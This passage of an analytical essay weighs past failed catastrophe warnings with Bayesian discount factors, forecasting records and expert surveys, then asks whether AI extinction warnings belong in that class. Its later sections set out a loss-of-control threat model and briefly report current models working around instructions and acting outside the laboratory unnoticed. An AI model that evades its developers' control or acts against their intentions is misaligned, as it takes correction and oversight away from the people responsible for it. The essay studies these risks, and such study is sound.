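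One case matters so much because a success is ten times as likely with a factor of 1 as with a factor of 0.1. A failure favors 0.1 by only 1.1 to 1, so it takes about 24 failures to offset one success.

The answer could easily depend on how ozone depletion is classified. Counting it as a success, because the ozone layer did become thinner, gives a factor of 0.83, while counting only disasters that threaten civilisation gives 0.35. The classification also matters in a more refined method that treats all factors between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. The mean is then 0.41 after ten failures and 0.61 after nine failures and one success. Reclassifying ozone depletion as a success multiplies the answer by 2.4 in the simple method and by 1.5 in the refined one, while switching methods changes it by a factor of only 1.2 or 1.4.

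Warnings can understate a danger, as the ozone models of 1984 did by leaving out the process that made the damage worse. Both versions also assume this never happens. If we add a third possible factor of 2, again with equal weights, the mean is 0.48 after ten failures but 1.25 after nine failures and one success. In the second case, we would have to raise the next estimate instead of lowering it.

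The probabilities people stated matter even more than the method. The next table goes back to two possible factors and ten warnings.

| Each warning said | Mean factor if none came true | Mean factor if one came true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Ten failed warnings that each gave a 50 percent chance of catastrophe justify almost the whole tenfold discount, and one correct warning would barely reduce it. If each had given a 1 percent chance, the ten failures would justify hardly any discount. A discount based on warnings that famines and wars were probable therefore shouldn't automatically apply to someone who warns of a 10 percent chance, because it is far from obvious that both exaggerate by the same factor.

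Most of the six warnings can't go into this calculation because they came without a probability. Anyone who wants to score them has to invent one for each.

### Related, averted and hand-picked cases

Real lists of failed warnings rarely consist of ten independent trials. The table below shows how some common complications change the result for ten warnings at 10 percent each.

| What we know about the warnings | Mean discount factor |
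|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.55 |
| Ten unrelated failures | 0.35 |
| Nine unrelated failures, with an untested tenth case left out | 0.37 |
| Ten failures in three groups, each of which had to succeed or fail together | 0.49 |
| Ten failures that all had to succeed or fail together | 0.53 |
| Ten unrelated failures from a list half as likely to include a success as a failure | 0.44 |
| Ten failures that someone picked because they failed | 0.55 |

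Related warnings provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For example, the list in Palladium includes three fears of nuclear war that all proved wrong because no war came, so they count as roughly one failure.

A hand-picked list of ten failures leaves the mean at 0.55, because whoever compiled it could have found ten failures whether the warnings were well calibrated or ten times too high.

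Wrongly counting an untested case as a failure hardly matters, since leaving it out moves the factor only from 0.35 to 0.37. Averted harm is a much bigger problem. Suppose half of all warnings describe real dangers, and people prevent four out of five of those. Harm then follows only one warning in ten, and a critic who looks only at outcomes might conclude that nine in ten described imaginary dangers, when the true figure is five in ten.

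How to score an averted harm depends on what the forecaster meant. A forecast of the chance of disaster if nobody acted counts as a success, but one that already allowed for people preventing the disaster counts as a failure. The early ozone estimates were of the first kind, so counting them as successes relies on a simulation of what would have happened without action, while most of the other entries rely on observation.

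### When being convinced is evidence

People who worry about a new technology have usually read an argument they found convincing, and they seldom rely on statistics. Whether that argument should change anyone's mind depends on how often equally convincing arguments are wrong.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes how, when he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. The books seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He then read other cranks, whose cases seemed overwhelming too. Their theories contradicted one another, so he knew that at least some of the arguments that convinced him were false. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in that field and should accept what professional archaeologists believed.

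In terms of probability, the odds that a claim is true after hearing an argument are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

P(convincing argument | claim true) / P(convincing argument | claim false)

Suppose you thought a catastrophe had a 2 percent chance, and that you would find the argument for it convincing 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio of those two rates is 3, so finding the argument convincing should raise your estimate to about 6 percent. If false alarms convince you only 6 percent of the time, the ratio is 10 and your estimate should rise to about 17 percent. If they convince you 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 1 and your estimate should stay at 2 percent, however impressive the argument was.

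This rule supports scepticism less than sceptics sometimes think. Ignoring an argument leaves you with your earlier estimate, not with zero, and that estimate still needs a basis. The rule applies equally to convincing arguments that a technology is safe. Alexander limits it to fields he knows little about, especially those notorious for misleading arguments. He adds that only people who follow arguments to strange conclusions can find out when a basic belief is wrong.

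A reader who can check the steps of an argument can also judge it better than one who knows only that it seems convincing. Bethe could calculate the rate of the reaction in Teller's idea about burning nitrogen, so he didn't have to judge the idea by how plausible it sounded.

Nobody appears to have measured the ratio directly for warnings of catastrophe. To do so, researchers would need to collect old warnings, some right and some wrong, and show them in their original wording to readers who didn't know the outcomes. They would then compare the share of readers convinced by the true warnings with the share convinced by the false ones, separately for specialists and outsiders. Suitable readers would be hard to find, since most educated people know what happened to the ozone layer.

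*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by AI language models, notes that true explanations are consistent with themselves, while someone defending a false explanation often has to hide contradictions. But a misleading argument can take whatever form persuades best, because it doesn't have to fit the facts.

The closest experiments use language models as the persuaders. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model with its safeguards removed then argued for or against the theory. A separate fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief rose 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference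 in size between these shifts could have been due to chance, so the average effect suggests a likelihood ratio near 1.

Very large changes of mind were more informative. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16 percent changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. Since nearly all the theories were false, shifts that large were about twice as common toward the truth as away from it. Being completely won over may therefore be some evidence that a claim is true, but a ratio of about 2 would only raise a probability of 2 percent to 4 or 5 percent.

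In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told a standard model to use only accurate arguments. The case against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but the case for them now raised it by only 4.6. Someone judging a warning could apply the same filter by checking its factual claims before asking whether the whole argument is persuasive. The filter is imperfect because even accurate statements raised belief in mostly false theories.

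In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions on science, logic and probability with definite answers. They found only limited evidence that models were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. The advantage appeared only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. This result broadly fits Alexander's view that he can trust his judgement in some fields but not others.

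Their experiments also show why a record of outcomes is valuable. When participants found out after each conversation whether they had been right, they followed a consistently accurate model 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate model 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. People who hear warnings about new technologies usually lack this feedback, since they may wait decades to learn who was right.

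These results are a good reason not to assume that the likelihood ratio for warnings of catastrophe is large, particularly for readers outside the field. They don't establish what the ratio is, because chatting with a language model for a few minutes is unlike studying a technical argument for a month, and moving 12 points along a scale is not the same as being convinced.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

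We can also estimate a discount by checking how old forecasts turned out, which works fairly well where there are long series of data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested statistical models on annual figures from many countries. For economic variables that tend to return to a stable average, it found two models reasonably well calibrated 10 and even 25 years ahead.

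Human forecasts about technology have left a much poorer record. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. A forecast from 1964 said that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", without explaining what would count as one. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. Often there was no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether the correct ones had been easy to make.

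Psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing precise questions and waiting. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

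| Forecasts for 25 years | Average forecast | What happened | Implied discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country becomes a declared nuclear power | About 18% | 12% | About 0.7 |
| Border changes or region secedes | About 20% | 23% | About 1.15 |

Forecasters exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons by about half, but they slightly underestimated how many borders would change. Lowering every alarming forecast would have improved the nuclear forecasts but made the border forecasts worse.

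Even these discount factors depend on a few events. The 12 percent comes from five positive answers to 42 questions, but those answers involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the lists in both years. If North Korea had never tested a bomb, the implied factor would have been 0.4. If Iran had tested one, the factor would have been about 0.9, and this was the only alternative history of this kind that Tetlock and colleagues considered moderately plausible. The same problem arises in deciding how to count ozone, but here the questions are precise and the probabilities are stated.

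Expertise reduced false alarms about nuclear proliferation but made little difference on borders. When proliferation specialists gave more than a 50 percent chance that a country would go nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for everyone else. On borders, specialists were wrong 24 percent of the time and others 27 percent.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists gave 11 percent on average and the others 18 percent. Nobody used one, which favours the specialists, but by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 (0.89 divided by 0.82). Tetlock and colleagues point out that a single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking.

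The study by Tetlock and colleagues is small, and the forecasters had about a minute for each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to round it down to zero. Most importantly, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving events that had happened before. Catastrophes from new technology have no such history, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) names slow feedback and a lack of good stand-ins for the long-run outcome as the main obstacles to forecasting them.

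More recent results also differ by subject. Participants in the 2022 tournament scored by the Forecasting Research Institute underestimated AI progress but were much too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

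Always predicting that nothing would change scored better than the individual forecasters in that tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Until a catastrophe happens, someone who ignores every warning of one will have an excellent score for the same reason.

Muehlhauser (2016) found that early AI researchers were too optimistic about human-level machines, but that later writers often exaggerate how much. The exaggeration matters because some people give AI forecasts an extra discount for promises that researchers have been making since the 1950s. Writers often quote Herbert Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in many jobs. Life magazine attributed a still bolder prediction to Marvin Minsky in 1970, but he denied making it. In a survey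 of 67 computer scientists two years later, only 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. People who quote only Simon and Minsky are relying on hand-picked examples, which are also predictions about what machines would be able to do, not about danger.

### Heavy, modest or no discount

A heavy discount multiplies estimates by 0.1 or less. Palladium's list of failed apocalypses supports a discount that large only under demanding assumptions. If the typical failed warning was of a 10 percent chance of disaster, it takes about 30 unrelated failures and no successes to bring the mean factor in the two-factor example down to 0.15. The list must also be a fair sample, and people must not have averted any of the harms. The assumptions are much easier to meet for forecasters who called disaster likely, since ten failed warnings of a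 50 percent chance are enough. A heavy discount is therefore reasonable for confident predictions of doom from people or movements that have made several before.

Even then, nobody can use a record of false alarms to lower a risk estimate from 10 percent to one in a million. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of false alarms, that would take about three million unrelated ones. Anyone who wants to call a risk negligible needs evidence about the danger itself, such as the measurements of nitrogen fusion.

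Applying no discount means believing that the record is uninformative, that the new forecasters are better than the old ones, or that they have already corrected for it. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, gives some support to the second belief. He describes people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important when he thought that was a bad bet, and they turned out to be right. This is a good reason to take their views on AI's progress seriously, but Matthews doesn't claim that it proves their exact assessment of the dangers.

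Forecasters may already have lowered their estimates to account for past failed warnings. For example, a forecaster might start with an estimate of 30 percent, remember how often such warnings have failed, and publish 10 percent. A reader who then cuts the 10 percent to a third for the same reason has counted the record twice. Forecasters could prevent this by publishing their estimates from both before and after the discount.

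A modest discount, which multiplies an estimate by about 0.3 to 0.8, needs the least extreme assumptions. It would turn a 10 percent estimate into 3 to 8 percent. The assumptions are that some of the failures were genuine and unrelated, that at least one warning may have been right, and that whoever compiled the list probably favoured one side. Most of the illustrations with ten warnings at 10 percent fall within this range, as does Tetlock's result for nuclear proliferation, but his result for borders does not.

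That range is a judgement, and better data could move it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI developments 6 to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The results would soon show which groups exaggerate how fast AI improves. To find out which groups exaggerate its dangers, the organisers would also have to ask for the probabilities of specific harms, such as AI systems injuring a given number of people or causing a given financial loss.

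## Whether AI belongs with these cases

Past failed warnings are a reason to discount warnings about AI only if AI belongs in the same reference class. The probability claimed also matters, because a record of failures counts for much more against an estimate of 70 percent than against one of 2 percent.

### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its most recent survey on catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked respondents how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents answered for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

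| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The published highlights do not give the number of respondents. Neither row is an overall estimate, which would depend on how likely each future is. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6 percent. Unlike the early ozone estimates, these also allow for people reacting to danger. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died.

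In the most cited older survey, from 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is so far above the median that a minority must have given very high numbers. The question set no deadline. The organisers also tried three other wordings, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5 percent for three of the four versions and 10 percent for the other.

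Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't show that the 5 percent estimate is wrong. A more relevant worry is that people who fear AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. In an extreme example, the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a slightly different version of the question beforehand, and their mean estimate was 50.5 percent.

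*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main answer. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent, since a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about something likelier. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result does not show how likely they think extinction is, since someone could hold that view with an estimate of 2 percent or 50 percent.

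*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the same 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Almost all gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers are far from independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the earlier surveys.

The estimates that attract the most attention come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate and those of Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher estimates, and The Jerusalem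 Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives Neel Nanda's. The highest and lowest estimates in the table come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Under 0.01% | "Doom", loosely defined |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
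| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction, no date |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", no date |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
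| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "Doom", loosely defined |

Averaging the figures in this table would be a mistake because their outcomes, deadlines and conditions differ, and because journalists are more likely to report a striking number than a dull one. Axios says that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. If so, it is unclear what multiplying that figure by a discount factor would achieve.

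### Comparing the features

The next table compares AI with the six earlier warnings. The entries for the earlier warnings describe the situation when people first raised the alarm, except that the probabilities include later estimates.

| Warning | Stated probability | Did insiders warn? | Could a calculation settle it? | Could anyone test it on a small scale? | Was there a known remedy? | Did the technology exist? |
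|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | None | Yes | Largely | Yes, by measuring nitrogen fusion | Yes, not firing the bomb | No |
| Black holes and strangelets | None from most critics | No | Only with help from astronomy | No, but nature had run similar collisions | Yes, not running the collider | Nearly |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, containment | Yes |
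| Ozone depletion | None, only a predicted loss | No, outside chemists did | Partly | Yes, for most steps | Yes, ending the use of CFCs | Yes |
| Year 2000 problem | 30–70% for a recession | Yes | No | Yes, one computer at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | 0.5% for extinction by accident, 5% by weapons | Yes | Partly | No | Only on paper | No |
| AI catastrophe | 2–10% by 2100 | Yes | No | Some steps | Only in part | In part |

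No earlier case matches AI in every column. Recombinant DNA is close in two respects, since the researchers themselves raised the alarm and could test parts of it safely. But biologists had physical containment from the start and soon had weakened bacteria. Hubinger says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

Not building such a system would avert the danger, just as leaving a collider switched off would have, but every leading company and country would have to hold back. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of those companies, says that the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown do not yet exist.

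The clearest difference between AI and the fear of igniting the atmosphere is that AI has no comparable calculation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate an upper limit on the heat from burning nitrogen because they could use physics to work out how fast nuclei collide. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how many computations a brain performs, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such estimates do not address whether people would lose control of AI.

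None of this makes a catastrophe more likely. A warning that nobody can settle by calculation is harder to confirm or refute, so the argument about AI will probably last longer than the one about nitrogen. Six cases are far too few to show which columns correlate with correct warnings.

### No reference class, or too many

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject every reference class proposed for AI catastrophe, object to governments using forecasts of it, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using the results. They argue that a government that restricts people, for instance by stopping companies from releasing models that anyone can download, owes them an explanation based on more than a forecaster's hunch.

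They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under one common rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up.

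The last reason is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the prediction. Selection could also work in the other direction. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, and those paid to build it have a motive to think it safe. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

We can't use past accuracy to decide whom to believe either. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the questions answered so far.

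The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid making a judgement, because allowing development to continue is also a policy, and it makes sense only if the danger is small enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect readers to reject an 80 percent forecast that aliens will land within ten years. Readers can do that without any reference class for alien landings, so they must already have some rough probability in mind. The objection gives a minister good reason to ask for the argument behind a figure of 10 percent, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

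Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, takes the opposite approach and collects as many reference classes as possible. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Freitas-Groff estimates how often the equivalent of extinction occurs in each class and lists reasons for and against using that class. The table shows some of the weighted averages.

| Reference class | Average | A reason for doubt |
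|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears | 6.7% | Animals may die out for different reasons |
| Threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction | 3.9% | Depends heavily on the starting assumption |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | 2.3% | A faulty car is very unlike a hostile AI |
| AI systems so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | The extrapolation is hard to defend |
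| Asteroids, bioterrorism and other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | An asteroid has no aims |

Depending on how the classes are combined, the prior probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700.

In the second row, the estimate of AI risk changes greatly with small choices about which past inventions to count as threatening, such as whether to include the railway. Freitas-Groff uses a prior that gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n threatening inventions and no extinctions. Seven such inventions give about 6 percent and 81 give about 0.6 percent, which are close to the ends of the range for that class.

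Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows what someone must believe to reach a given estimate. High estimates depend mostly on comparing AI to humans, and humans to the animals they displaced. The reply is a fair defence of listing the classes but not of averaging them, because Freitas-Groff chose the weights partly by intuition.

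Comparing AI with these classes is most useful for testing extreme claims. Most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above one in two, so Irving's and Williams's estimates need a specific argument that AI is worse than nearly everything it resembles. Estimates near zero also need a specific argument, because the classes that support them consist largely of accidents and natural events, which can't adapt when people try to stop them.

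### Whether expert backing makes a difference

Landau-Taylor, Recht and Mueller would put AI in a narrower class: apocalypses that never came. A common reply is that earlier scares lacked expert backing. Some Victorian doctors thought the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, but they did not expect railways to cause human extinction. The prominent critics of particle colliders came from outside the field.

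Warnings about AI, by contrast, come from the people building it. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, see "a real risk" that AI research, once automated, will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

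The reply holds for trains and colliders but not for the other cases. Teller was an expert when he asked about nitrogen, as was Berg when he asked about SV40, and both dangers proved absent or very small. Ehrlich was a biologist. Rowland and Molina were also experts, and they were right. Expert backing is therefore a good way to tell serious warnings from silly ones, but it is much less useful for judging whether a warning is true.

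It is also unclear whether AI researchers' expertise extends to AI's effects on society. Someone can know exactly how to train a model without having special insight into how governments, companies and armies will respond to it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. It also mentions Hinton's remark that his pessimism comes partly from being "mildly depressed".

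But Fisher and Severini set aside whether the effects would be good or bad. Technical knowledge is more relevant to some parts of that question. For example, the engineers who train a model are well placed to know whether it follows instructions and whether they could tell if it didn't.

Skeptics who expect AI warnings to fail like earlier ones can still argue that AI researchers are repeating an old mistake by assuming that what is possible in principle will happen soon. Drexler made that mistake in his timetable for nanotechnology. The criticism is weaker against forecasts of AI capabilities, because much of what seemed distant in 2022 has already happened. It could still apply to the claim that capable AI will lead to catastrophe.

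### How low the bar should be

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people can take a warning seriously without first deciding whether it is probably true. The worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home a patient who is having one would be far worse.

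Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had argued for hours that rubber seals might fail in the cold. The shuttle programme's managers pressed for a launch, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but NASA's engineers thought the true figure was nearer 1 in 100.

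For AI, Price suggests borrowing a standard from airlines, which have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price says this is very crude. A flight lasts a few hours, while the estimates for AI cover decades. Still, a 10 percent estimate would have to be divided by a million to reach that level, and no record of false alarms comes close to justifying so large a discount.

One objection is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, and that we have to rely on the expertise of those making the claim. This is a good answer to someone who refuses to look into the matter, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend or give up, which depends on whether the claimed probabilities are roughly right.

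Some people fear that if careful developers paused, a reckless government would build the technology first, which could be catastrophic too. Price's principle sets a low bar, so under it we should look into that fear as well, but it gives us no way to decide which fear should carry more weight. Price recommends giving attention to both the immediate and the long-term risks of AI. That seems right, and it is a much smaller request than a pause.

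### How much of the warning is still argument

The argument that AI could escape human control has four main links:

1. Developers build systems that are more capable than people at most things that matter for gaining power.
2. Some of these systems act against their developers' intentions.
3. The developers fail to notice, or fail to stop them.
4. The result is a catastrophe that people can't reverse.

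The first link has the most evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model in April 2026 could complete software tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half, with an 80 percent success rate. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that length to more than double by the end of the year. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. This is fast progress towards the first link, but it doesn't complete it, because software is only one of the skills that matter for gaining power.

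The second link depends on what AI systems tend to do as well as on what they can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that assessing the risk includes finding out how often, and why, systems use their abilities against their developers' wishes. Developers can look for such behaviour in today's models, but it is hard to interpret. We would expect some models to work around instructions if advanced AI is going to be dangerous, but also if today's models are merely clumsy and developers will gradually fix them. Seeing a model do so is therefore probably only modest evidence for one possibility over the other.

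These incidents show that a current model can do things its developers don't want outside the laboratory without their noticing immediately. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. Nobody observed a model resisting correction or trying to gain power. We would expect such incidents if advanced AI is going to be dangerous, but also if today's models are merely clumsy and developers will gradually fix them, so the likelihood ratio between the two is probably modest.

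Evidence on the third link is mixed. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which suggests that developers might fail to stop a dangerous system. But some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, so a developer can at least hold a system back. Neither fact shows what would happen if a system resisted its developers' attempts to correct it.

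Nobody has observed the fourth link. In mid-2025 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged that AI's ability to undermine human control was growing but still too weak to cause a loss of control. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and Christiano's more recent warning suggests that some insiders would now be less confident of that. But the warning is a judgement about the evidence and adds no new observation.

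AI warnings therefore now have some evidence behind them, but the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe still rests on argument alone. The ozone warning was in a similar position in about 1976, when chemists had found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere but nobody had yet seen any ozone loss from CFCs. An important difference is that chlorine behaves the same in small and large amounts, whereas an AI model may behave well because it is too weak to escape control. Its good behaviour is then only limited evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

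### Have the AI warnings already failed?

Some critics say that people who warn about AI have already raised false alarms. Testing this requires dated predictions of harm, and the best-known warnings don't include dates. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause without saying when disaster would otherwise come. A one-sentence statement later that year, quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, asked governments to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no date or probability. Yudkowsky's "we are all going to die" has no date either.

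OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about uses such as fake news. It did not predict a catastrophe, so the delay, which critics often cite, is a weak example of a catastrophe warning. Proposals to regulate models above a certain size are also weak examples, because a person can want a rule for something that is only 1 percent likely to go wrong.

Here are some predictions that do have dates:

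| Prediction | Made in | Due by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress will look like "a straight line to infinity" (Henry Adams) | 1909 | 2025 | Wrong, but not a prediction of harm |
| Extinction within three years, 70% likely without regulation or a slowdown (Williams) | 2026 | 2029 | Not due |
| Extinction within a decade, over 10% likely (Hubinger) | 2026 | 2036 | Not due |
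| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event, 62% likely (median expert) | 2026 | 2050 | Not due |

The first comes from Fisher and Severini, who describe Adams as a forerunner of today's believers in runaway progress. The list is short and not a fair sample. None of its predictions of harm has come true or failed yet, so people who warn about AI can't claim a good record.

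Williams's estimate will be the first of these that can be checked. If humanity is still here in late 2029 and there has been no regulation or slowdown, a rival who gave extinction a 5 percent chance will have done better by a likelihood ratio of about three to one. But regulation or a slowdown may well come first. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, but that didn't count because the models had already been released. Williams's critics and defenders could easily disagree in the same way about what counts as regulation.

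Hubinger's estimate will be even harder to judge. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour an estimate of 1 percent over Hubinger's by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

Smaller harms should provide an earlier test. The experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that an AI event on the scale in the last row, if it happens, would come by 2031, and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians, a rough method, puts the experts' estimate of such an event at about 15 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. The superforecasters were slightly more worried and gave a 70 percent chance by 2050, while the median member of the public said 35 percent.

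Such an event would show that AI can do serious damage, but it might reveal little about losing control of AI. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and faulty code with no aims of its own can make a power grid fail.
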